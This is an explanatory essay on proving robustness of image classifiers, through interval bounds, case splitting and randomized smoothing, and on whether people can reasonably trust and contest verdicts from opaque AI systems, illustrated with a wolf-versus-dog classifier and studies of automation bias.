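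## What can be proved about images nobody has tested?

Test records and conformal prediction depend on samples, so they support conclusions about a source of photographs as a whole. A certificate is a proof of the classifier's verdict on every image in a stated set. It doesn't require running the classifier on each image or knowing how often such images occur.

Suppose the set contains every picture that differs from a known photograph by at most one brightness level in each of its 150,528 numbers. Each number can be one level lower, one level higher or unchanged, which makes 3^150,528 pictures, or about 10^71,820. A single proof can cover all of them, while testing could cover only a negligible share. But the pictures all look the same to a person, so the proof may help a user with a new photograph of a wolf less than one would expect from the number of pictures it covers.

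### Bounding the score

A network's steps are simple enough to apply to ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Interval bound propagation does this layer by layer. The two-pixel network gives the picture with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3 a score of 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.2 for "dog". Let each pixel vary by up to 0.05, so that x1 lies between 0.75 and 0.85 and x2 between 0.25 and 0.35. Then:

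- x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and so does h1.
- x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does h2.
- The score, 2·h1 − h2, is at least 2·0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This proves the verdict "dog" for every picture in the set.

If each pixel can now vary by up to 0.15, the same steps give h1 a range from 0.2 to 0.8 and h2 a range from 0 to 0.4, so the lower bound on the score is 2·0.2 − 0.4 = 0.0. That is below the threshold, so the calculation proves nothing. Yet every picture in this set also gets "dog", because the lowest score any of them has is 0.3, at x1 = 0.65 and x2 = 0.45. The bound is too low because the calculation combines the lowest h1, which requires x1 = 0.65, with the highest h2, which requires x1 = 0.95, and no picture can have both.

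A method like this is sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever it proves is true but it fails to prove some true things. If it fails, the user still doesn't know whether the verdict changes somewhere in the set. When each pixel may vary by r, the bound for this picture is 0.9 − 6r, so the method proves "dog" for any r below about 0.117, though the true limit is 0.175.

The computed ranges usually become looser with depth, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, addressed this by including the bounds in training, which then adjusted the weights to keep the ranges narrow. The resulting bounds can be tight, even though the same calculation gives weak bounds for most networks. Such training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary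 pictures.

### Splitting into cases

Given enough time, a complete method always finds either a proof or a counterexample. For the set in which each pixel varies by 0.15, splitting the problem in two is enough. The first neuron is on for every picture in the set, since x1 − x2 is never below 0.2. The second is on for some pictures and off for others, so each of those cases is checked separately.

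- If it is off, the score is 2·h1, which is at least 0.4.
- If it is on, the score is x1 − 3·x2 + 1, which is at least 0.65 − 1.35 + 1 = 0.3.

Both bounds exceed 0.2, so the verdict is "dog" for the whole set.

Twenty such undecided neurons could produce more than a million cases, and a real network can have thousands of these neurons. Verification tools use branch and bound to avoid checking most of these cases individually. They calculate a rough bound for each case, drop the case if the bound proves the verdict, and split only the cases that remain.

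This often works, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual competition for verification tools, describes networks that show where the difficulty comes from, because they encode logical puzzles. Solving a puzzle means deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for its variables makes a long formula true. A tool that could quickly verify every network could quickly solve every such puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can do that. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the competition, but none of the puzzles had more than 100 variables.

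### Certificates from random noise

Interval bounds and case splitting both require the classifier's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a certificate just by running the classifier many times. They add random noise to every number in the photograph, run the original ("base") classifier on the noisy copy, and repeat. The most common label is the verdict of a new, "smoothed" classifier.

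Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same verdict to every image whose distance from the photograph is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's numbers, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "dog" and 10% "not a dog", then R = 0.25·(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

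The proof covers every base classifier compatible with these probabilities. With two labels, moving the picture by a distance d lowers the probability of "dog" the most when the boundary between the labels is flat and perpendicular to the movement. In that case, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts the result back into a probability. For d = 0.4 in the example, that is Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 0.68, so "dog" is still the most common label. Cohen and colleagues also prove that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

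Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so developers estimate it, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Suppose they run the base classifier on 300 noisy copies and it labels every one "dog". By the same formula as for 300 correct verdicts in a test, pA is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.16. With 3,000 copies, all labelled "dog", the radius would be about 1.55. Because the developers generate the noise themselves, they can make the copies a random sample of the right source, which the photographs in a test often may not be.

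The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier might label the original photograph "not a dog" even though it labels most noisy copies "dog", and a tiny change to the photograph might still fool it. A user who wants the guarantee must therefore use the smoothed classifier, which requires running the base classifier hundreds or thousands of times to estimate each verdict, with a small chance of error. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the animal harder to recognize. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate with noise of σ = 0.25 and 44% accurate with σ = 1.

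### How large a network, and how small a change?

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with bounds much tighter than plain intervals. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model.

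The largest image classifier in the competition was VGG-16, which has 138 million weights and takes full-sized photographs. The 18 tasks for it allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture, and the winner proved all of them, with a time limit that averaged 20 minutes per task. Vision transformers are much harder to verify. The two in the competition had at most 76,000 weights, about a thousandth of the base model's 86 million. When each number in the image could vary by 1/255, or one brightness level, the winner proved 123 of 200 verdicts stable within 100 seconds each. For a group of traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any of the 45 claims, and the winner refuted 36 of them.

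These shares don't show how often a verdict on an ordinary photograph can be certified, because the organisers of several groups of tasks had removed the easy cases. Certified accuracy is a better measure: the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which someone can prove that no allowed change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report it for six convolutional networks trained to be verifiable, testing each on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures with ten labels, one network was 83.5% accurate and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. A wider version was 85.4% accurate, but its certified accuracy was 60.3%. The tool ran out of time on 14% of the wider network's images, compared with 7% for the other.

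Progress on such networks is slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) claims the best certified accuracy for standard architectures on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels, but its average improvement is 0.37 percentage points.

Developers can certify much larger networks if they design them so that the score can't change quickly. Multiplying the limits on how fast each layer's output can change gives a limit for the whole network. In the two-pixel network, the first layer can at most double the larger pixel change and the second can at most triple the result, so the combined limit is 6. The score is 0.7 above the threshold, so the certified radius is 0.7/6, or about 0.117, the same as with interval bounds. With many layers, the product usually becomes far too large to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this with layers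 that rotate or reflect lists of numbers without stretching them. Each of these layers has a limit of 1, so any sequence of them also has a limit of 1. The researchers trained networks with up to two billion weights this way.

| Results | Test images | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in each number | 83.5% | 66.0% |
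| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in each number | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Ladner and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 1/255 in each number | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | distance of 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | distance of 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A distance of 1 is enough to change one number from black to white, or 1,000 numbers by 8 brightness levels each. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, it changes each number by about two-thirds of a level.

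Smoothing still certifies more of ImageNet, though its guarantees hold only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5 and 37% at a distance of 1. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised the figure at 0.5 to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates images, before running the classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that methods using diffusion models still had the best certified accuracy on ImageNet but took 9 to 12 times as long as its own method. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a distance of 1.5.

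A verification tool can also have bugs. One tool in the competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one, on a group of tasks whose designers had hidden counterexamples in the networks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 verdicts of the small vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123. The designers of that group had removed the images with known counterexamples, so the results can't be used to check whether ACT's proofs are correct.

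Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so when the network runs, an image with a score very close to the threshold may get a different label from the one proved. A certificate also applies only to the weights that the tool examined, so developers need a new one after an update.

### Beyond small changes

Suppose the user has a certificate with a radius of 1 for a photograph of a wolf, and photographs the same wolf again a minute later. If the two photographs differ by 50 brightness levels in each of their 150,528 numbers, the distance between them is about 76, so the certificate doesn't cover the second photograph.

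Researchers therefore try to describe sets of pictures that differ in more meaningful ways, such as in lighting. In the two-pixel network, a change in light can make both pixels brighter or darker by the same amount, up to 0.2. If the pixels start at 0.8 and 0.3, their difference stays at 0.5, so h1 is always 0.5. The other neuron, h2, is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 2·0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which proves "dog" for every such change. If each pixel could vary by 0.2 independently, the verdict could change, because the picture with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5 scores only 0.1.

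A single number, the angle, can also describe a rotation, but the pixels change with it in a complicated way. If a tool gives each pixel a separate range that covers all the angles, the resulting set includes many pictures that aren't rotations of the original image. Dividing the angles into narrow bands excludes many of these pictures. In 2019 Balunović and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by tracking how each pixel changes with the angle.

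Weather is harder to describe mathematically. A simple formula for fog mixes every pixel with the same grey, and a proof could cover every strength of that mixture. But real fog hides distant trees more than a nearby wolf, so the proof would not cover photographs taken in real fog.

The competition included several sets of tasks of this wider kind. In one set, tools had to prove or refute claims that a classifier of indoor objects kept its verdict when the camera moved. The winner proved 93 of 100 claims and refuted 6, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another set used a single network that combined a generator of slanted handwritten digits with a classifier. Six tools settled all 72 tasks, 64 of them with proofs.

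Developers might one day use a similar approach to prove something about wolf pictures nobody has tested. They could join a generator of wolf pictures to the dog classifier and try to prove that every picture generated from a range of settings gets "not a dog". One task in the competition already resembles this. A generator receives a distance and produces a picture of a car that far ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools had to prove or refute claims that the estimate would be close to the distance given to the generator. The winner proved 8 of 21 such claims and refuted 12.

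But the generator is another opaque network, and someone would have to check that its pictures show wolves. It would also almost certainly never produce the exact pixels of the user's photograph. The proof could cover small changes to each generated picture, but the user would still need to know that her photograph was close enough to one of those pictures.

### Proving a verdict correct

A certificate shows that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier labels a wolf "dog", a tool may be able to prove that it also labels every slightly altered version "dog". *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the distance around the altered picture within which the classifier is certified to keep the wrong label.

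Proving a program correct requires an exact statement of what it should do, called a specification. This is easy to write for a program that sorts names, because the output must contain the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. Nobody has written a specification that defines "dog" in terms of pixels. A complete one would determine the right label for every picture, so a program that could apply it would make the trained classifier unnecessary.

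Developers prove that small changes to an image don't alter its label, as a substitute for proving the label correct. But sometimes a small change should alter the label. If a distant animal fills only ten pixels, a fairly small total change could erase it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures of digits so that people saw a different digit, while keeping the changes within the range where a classifier provably kept its label. The classifier was therefore guaranteed to mislabel the altered pictures.

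Specifications are easier to write when the inputs have a meaning. The competition includes networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, using five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Engineers can state rules for whole regions of these inputs without starting from a known example. Three tools settled all 186 tasks for these networks within about two minutes each. Other tasks require a proof of monotonicity, the property that helped the author in Liu and Lorini's example infer untested verdicts.

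### Does a proof explain the verdict?

For the two-pixel network, the first proof also explains why the score stays high. The first pixel is always at least 0.4 brighter than the second, and the two together are never bright enough to cancel the effect. For a large network, a proof may consist of thousands of cases, each with bounds on thousands of neurons. By Durán and Formanek's standard, a person can survey neither such a proof nor the network's own sums.

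Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts this proof relies partly on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as they would when accepting an experimental result. Duede and Davey disagree, because the program automated reasoning that people could have done themselves. They add that even an opaque machine can provide this kind of mathematical knowledge if its output is examined by a proof checker that automates human checking. Verification tools could meet that condition by writing proofs for a separate program to check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the competition.

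On either view, the user would gain a reason to believe the verdict, but not necessarily an explanation of how the classifier reached it. Randomised smoothing provides only a reason to believe the verdict, because its certificate holds for every base classifier with the same probabilities and so can't show how this particular one works.

Some certificates do explain part of a verdict. The two-pixel network labels the picture with x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.9 "not a dog". If x2 stays at 0.9 and x1 takes any value from 0 to 1, h1 is at most 0.1 and the score is at most 0.2, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the label is always "not a dog". The brightness of the second pixel is therefore an abductive explanation of this verdict. A tool that looked for such an explanation in the photograph of the cat might return thousands of pixel values that together guarantee "not a dog", but the photograph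 of the wolf would have different values in those places, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to it.

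## Is it reasonable to trust a classifier whose decisions nobody can trace?

Suppose a wildlife agency recommends the dog classifier to sheep farmers. At dusk, one farmer's trail camera photographs an animal near her flock, and the classifier labels it "not a dog". She may legally shoot a wolf that threatens her sheep, but she may not shoot her neighbour's husky. No certificate covers the photograph and she can't trace how the classifier reached its verdict, but she still has to decide whether to trust it.

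### Tools, people and institutions

Philosophers often distinguish trust from mere reliance. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) describes a widely accepted version of this distinction, in which someone we trust can betray us, but something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. The farmer is disappointed if her torch fails, but betrayed if a zoologist tells her the animal is a wolf without having looked at the photograph. On this view, it is appropriate to trust only someone who can take responsibility, so a person crossing a bridge relies on the bridge and trusts the engineers and builders.

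Some philosophers use a weaker notion of trust. C. Thi Nguyen, for example, says that a climber can trust a rope by no longer questioning whether it will hold. Koskinen replies that how the climber feels about the rope is separate from whether she has good reason to depend on it.

A person can also trust an institution that vouches for a tool. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol, which people have used for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They trust it because of clinical trials and because they believe the regulator wants to protect patients. The farmer's position is similar if she uses the classifier because the agency recommends it. She then needs to know whether the agency tested it on trail-camera photographs and whether the agency would admit a mistake, but she needn't know anything about the network's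 layers. Babic and colleagues add that institutions can abuse this kind of trust.

### Can anyone answer for an opaque instrument?

Koskinen argues that opaque AI doesn't fit the accepted account of trust among scientists. Her argument has three premises:

1. Scientists depend on results that they lack the expertise to check. This is acceptable only if they have good reason to trust the people responsible for those results.
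2. Nobody can take full, informed responsibility for an instrument unless somebody understands how it works.
3. Nobody understands how opaque AI programs reach their results.

It follows that scientists who use such programs depend on something that nobody can fully answer for. The first premise comes from a large literature on teamwork in science. Researchers have to trust that their colleagues were honest and careful, and that they made acceptable trade-offs between different kinds of error. If a colleague sorted the trail-camera photographs by hand, others could ask her why she counted doubtful animals as wolves.

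For the third premise, Koskinen describes a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. To a person it looks like a jumble of colours, but when it appears in a photograph, image classifiers label the scene a toaster. Koskinen notes that it isn't entirely clear why the patch works.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She cites the plaques she saw, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of all her earlier diagnoses. These are good reasons to accept her diagnosis, but neither she nor anyone else can be sure that the plaques led her to it, or that nothing irrelevant influenced her. If trust required a full account of how a judgment was reached, nobody could trust a human scientist either.

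Koskinen has answered that someone must at least be able to explain, on request, the criteria for individual classifications. Peters thinks that developers can offer something comparable by using explanation software together with details of the training and accuracy. He says scientists can trust developers whose models meet five conditions:

- They are accurate.
- Relevant experts have verified and validated them.
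- The developers design and update them together with scientists.
- The developers monitor and constrain them so that they stay reliable.
- Their explanations are understandable, consistent and faithful enough for the purpose.

He also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so an opaque model might deserve somewhat less of it than a human researcher.

Peters's objection to the second premise is convincing. His fifth condition is harder to meet than he suggests, although he admits that current methods may have a long way to go. He recommends checking whether methods such as LIME and SHAP agree, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that both came close to random guessing in their tests, so agreement between them may not mean much. Unlike a heatmap, which only shows a colleague where to look, the neuroradiologist's explanation lets the colleague judge whether the scan shows plaques and whether they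 support the diagnosis, whatever actually caused her to make it.

Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and a program could together form a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. Some philosophers who allow such combined agents require the human to be able to monitor the instrument, which rules out opaque programs. Andy Clark doesn't require this, but then the scientist has to answer for a program she can't monitor.

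Peters warns that Koskinen's position could let developers use a program's opacity as an excuse to deny responsibility for it. Koskinen replies that developers remain morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building a tool they can't fully answer for. The two seem to disagree here mostly about what to call the responsibility, and neither would let the agency blame the network if the farmer shot a husky.

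### Does a doctor know what an opaque system tells her?

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, discuss a doctor who uses a reliable but opaque system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. They argue that even if the prediction is correct, the doctor doesn't know the patient's risk. The system might malfunction, he couldn't tell if it did, and the stakes are high, so from his perspective his belief could easily have been false. If it is true, he was lucky, and they take knowledge to be incompatible with luck.

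A very low error rate may not be enough for knowledge if nothing distinguishes the mistaken cases from the others. Lotteries make this more plausible. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets has excellent evidence that it lost, but most people would say she doesn't know it lost until the result comes out.

Doctors can't check most blood tests themselves either, yet they seem to know the results, perhaps because laboratories regularly run samples with known values, which would reveal a faulty machine. If developers regularly tested a prediction system in a similar way, a doctor's belief in its prediction could not so easily be false, though the system would be just as opaque. Even a doctor who doesn't know that a patient's cancer will return may be right to recommend treatment, because people often have to act on probabilities.

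Babic and colleagues think the debate has focused too much on explanation. They compare an opaque model that predicts when patients will die with one that decides who receives donated organs. A doctor who knew how the first model made its prediction would still have to decide whether to tell the patient, and an unfair distribution of organs would still be unfair if the second model's decisions were explained.

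They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. An American appeal judge normally examines the reasons a trial judge gave, not what moved him. They argue that people affected by an algorithm likewise need to know whether its decisions are justifiable. If a model is reliable and its decisions are justifiable, people can trust it without understanding it.

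Another example from Babic and colleagues raises a difficulty for this view. They imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating organs that is fair except that patients who drive red sports cars are less likely to get an organ. Anyone who understood this rule would trust it less, so understanding isn't sufficient for trust. But people can object to the rule because they can see it. In an opaque network, the same fault could remain hidden until somebody thought to compare patients by car. Babic and colleagues also concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge, so the real cause of a decision is sometimes relevant.

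Their account also helps less with deciding what to believe. A good reason to believe that the animal is a wolf has to be evidence that it is one, and the farmer's evidence depends on the classifier's test record. Justifiability adds something when she decides what to do, because shooting, waiting and putting up a fence divide the risks differently between her sheep and her neighbour's dog.

*Critical Engagement* gives another reason for transparency, which is that doctors can improve their own judgement by assessing a model's reasons as they would a colleague's and changing their minds when the reasons are good. They could benefit in this way whether or not the model's reliability could be established by other means, but only if its stated reasons are faithful, or at least medically sound.

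### Evidence from outside the network

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that whether an opaque model can help scientists understand the world depends mainly on link uncertainty. This is her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is about.

She compares two image classifiers that work in roughly the same way and are about equally opaque. One detects melanoma in photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the model can help them understand why some moles need a biopsy. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers took it to support a theory about hormones before birth. There is little independent evidence for that link and some against it. Because the models are about equally opaque, opacity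 can't explain why only the first provides much understanding.

The dog classifier probably falls somewhere between them. Zoologists know a lot about how wolves look, but some wolf-dog hybrids are hard to identify without a DNA test. For these animals, the link between appearance and ancestry is weak, and studying the network would not strengthen it.

Strong evidence for a link doesn't show that a particular network uses it. In 2018, one skin-cancer classifier's developers reported that it was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph included a ruler, presumably because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Sullivan accepts that scientists need some idea of what a model relies on, and thinks heatmaps can help rule out models that use a snowy background to recognise wolves.

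Inductive risk is the risk of accepting something false or rejecting something true, and many philosophers hold that people need more evidence when such a mistake would do more harm. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that higher stakes require better external evidence for the link and better internal evidence that an explanation describes how the model works. Heatmaps of the sexual-orientation classifier showed that it focused heavily on make-up and hairstyle, which hormones before birth don't determine.

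Sullivan is writing about accepting a model as a source of understanding, not about acting on a single verdict, but a simple calculation shows how stakes affect the farmer too. Suppose the animal is either a wolf or a dog, p is the probability that it is a wolf, and shooting a dog would be 49 times as bad as sparing a wolf. The expected cost of shooting is 49·(1 − p) and the expected cost of not shooting is p, so she should shoot only if

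49·(1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.98

By the rule of three, about 150 "not a dog" verdicts from similar cameras, all correct, would support an error rate below 2%. If shooting a dog were 499 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the probability that the verdict is correct would have to exceed 0.998, and someone deciding whether to shoot would need about 1,500 such verdicts. The extra verdicts are needed because a mistake would do more harm, while the classifier is equally opaque in both cases.

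### People can't say how they recognise a dog

People recognise dogs at a glance and can't describe how they do it. If asked, they may mention the muzzle or the tail, but such answers don't always reflect how they decided. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers most often chose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

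If people trust human eyesight without tracing how it reaches its judgments, demanding more of a classifier could be a double standard. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) describes both sides of this debate. Zerilli and colleagues argue that many proposed rules would require more transparency from AI than anyone normally needs. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh hold that a higher standard for AI can be appropriate.

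Ross suggests comparing AI with experts instead of ordinary people. A patient can reasonably accept a specialist's diagnosis even though she would need years of similar training to follow the reasoning. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a process is trustworthy, so other signs might replace it. She also points out that opaque models are often the most powerful, and that a strict transparency rule would keep them out of medicine and public safety, where they could do the most good.

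A specialist's reasoning is opaque to the patient, but another specialist can usually follow it and say where it went wrong. Nobody can do that for a large network. The network is more like an expert who recognises things by eye, such as a dermatologist who may be sure about a mole before she can say why. But she can still look again when asked or consult a colleague, and she can lose her licence.

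Another difference is that people tend to make similar mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a way to measure this. Take two observers who are each right about 90% of a set of pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 82% of the pictures. If this actually happens on 91% of them, their error consistency is

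(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

An error consistency of 0 means that two observers' mistakes overlap only as much as chance would predict, and 1 means that they get exactly the same pictures wrong. Convolutional networks were highly consistent with one another, but hardly more consistent with people than chance would predict. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on far more pictures made mistakes more like people's, though a considerable gap remained. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) reanalysed such results in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* and found that many of the reported differences between networks could have been due to chance, but the overall difference between people and networks held up.

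People can more easily anticipate mistakes that they also make. The farmer knows that people misjudge animals at dusk because she does so herself. She has no similar experience from which to guess that a classifier might mistake a scene for a toaster.

People are less able to correct each other's mistakes when they share them. Suppose three rangers each misidentify 5% of wolves, independently. Their majority verdict is then wrong for only 3·0.05²·0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, of wolves. Real rangers would do worse, because they find the same photographs difficult. But three copies of a network with the same 5% error rate make identical mistakes, so their majority verdict is still wrong for 5% of wolves.

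People also have a long shared record of naming what they see. Everyone has seen others name thousands of animals, in all kinds of light, and has found out fairly soon when those people were wrong. A classifier's record is usually short, covers fewer conditions, and may no longer apply after an update.

These differences justify asking for more test evidence about a classifier, just as people would want to test a stranger whose eyesight worked in an unfamiliar way. But demanding a complete trace of every verdict would be a double standard, since no human observer could provide one.

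### Do people overrule wrong verdicts?

Agencies and hospitals often say that a person makes the final decision. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that trained human judgement can make up for much of what users don't know about an opaque system. In one of their examples, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an operator reviewing the video sees no weapon. The operator can correct the mistake because he can assess the verdict himself, but the farmer can't assess the verdict on her photograph.

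When a classifier chooses between two labels, overruling it corrects a mistake if it was wrong and creates one if it was right. If a user overrules 100 verdicts and the classifier was wrong on 40 of them, she corrects 40 mistakes and creates 60. To improve on the classifier, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she disagrees with it.

Several experiments have tested whether doctors can tell when a classifier is wrong about a medical image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the less experienced ones were right only 20 to 25% of the time, and the most experienced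 about 45%.

Explanations don't reliably solve this problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing trouble, including chest radiographs. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example to diagnose pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heatmaps, and those for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

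| Help from the AI model | Change in the clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, verdict only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, verdict and heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, verdict only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, verdict and heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps should have exposed the biased models, but they reduced the harm by only about two points, which could have been chance.

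*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice, with 220 physicians reading chest radiographs. One marked the suspicious area, and the other showed similar images from earlier cases. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with marked areas and 26.1% with similar images.

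Results from 2025 are a little more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 close-up photographs of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher when the system's verdict came with an explanation in dermatological terms than when it came alone. Eye-tracking showed that they looked harder when they disagreed with the system. In a study of tissue slides, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found that wrong advice led pathologists to abandon a correct estimate in 7% of cases, although the advice as a whole improved their estimates.

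These experiments differ too much for anyone to conclude that doctors have become better at resisting wrong advice. Most also included more wrong advice than a good system would give, which makes mistakes easier to study but doesn't show how often they would happen in a clinic.

People can also rely on a classifier too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same image. On average, the predictions didn't make them more accurate.

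A hospital can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding in advance which cases the software handles. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. This approach found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading than the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. In 2026 the researchers reported that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 in the other group. The trial is good evidence for the combination of software and radiologists, but it doesn't show how often the radiologists correctly overruled the software.

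Legal pressure may also affect whether doctors follow a classifier. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a doctor could in principle be liable for not using an accurate system that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. But the paper also describes the systems' opacity and their unreliability in practice as obstacles to any general duty to use them.

### Contesting a verdict

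Suppose the farmer catches the animal instead of shooting it. The agency runs the classifier, gets "not a dog", and keeps the animal as a wolf. The neighbour says it is her husky and wants it back.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and from recourse, which tells a person what to change to get a better result next time. A rejected job applicant may find it useful to hear that one more internship would have got her an interview, but that doesn't tell her whether the rejection was a mistake.

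Experts and developers have to show that a model is reliable, but the person contesting a decision has to find the error herself. Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactual explanations help her much, particularly when the error lies in the data or the computation. For example, a bank may tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. She wouldn't learn from this that somebody had typed in the wrong income. The neighbour would learn just as little if she were told that the verdict would have been "dog" if her husky had floppy ears.

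They propose letting people test a limited number of their own changes to an image. The neighbour could submit photographs of her husky in the same pose on grass and in snow. If the verdict changed with the background, she would have good grounds for demanding a review, even though nobody had explained the original verdict. Such tests would be less useful to someone who had no idea what to vary.

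She has an easier way to contest this verdict, because a microchip or DNA test could show that the animal is her dog. Many people have no such evidence. Someone whose job application was rejected can't prove she would have done the job well, so she depends much more on learning how the decision was made. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* makes a similar point about patients, who find it harder to give informed consent or contest a decision when they don't know how AI contributed to it.

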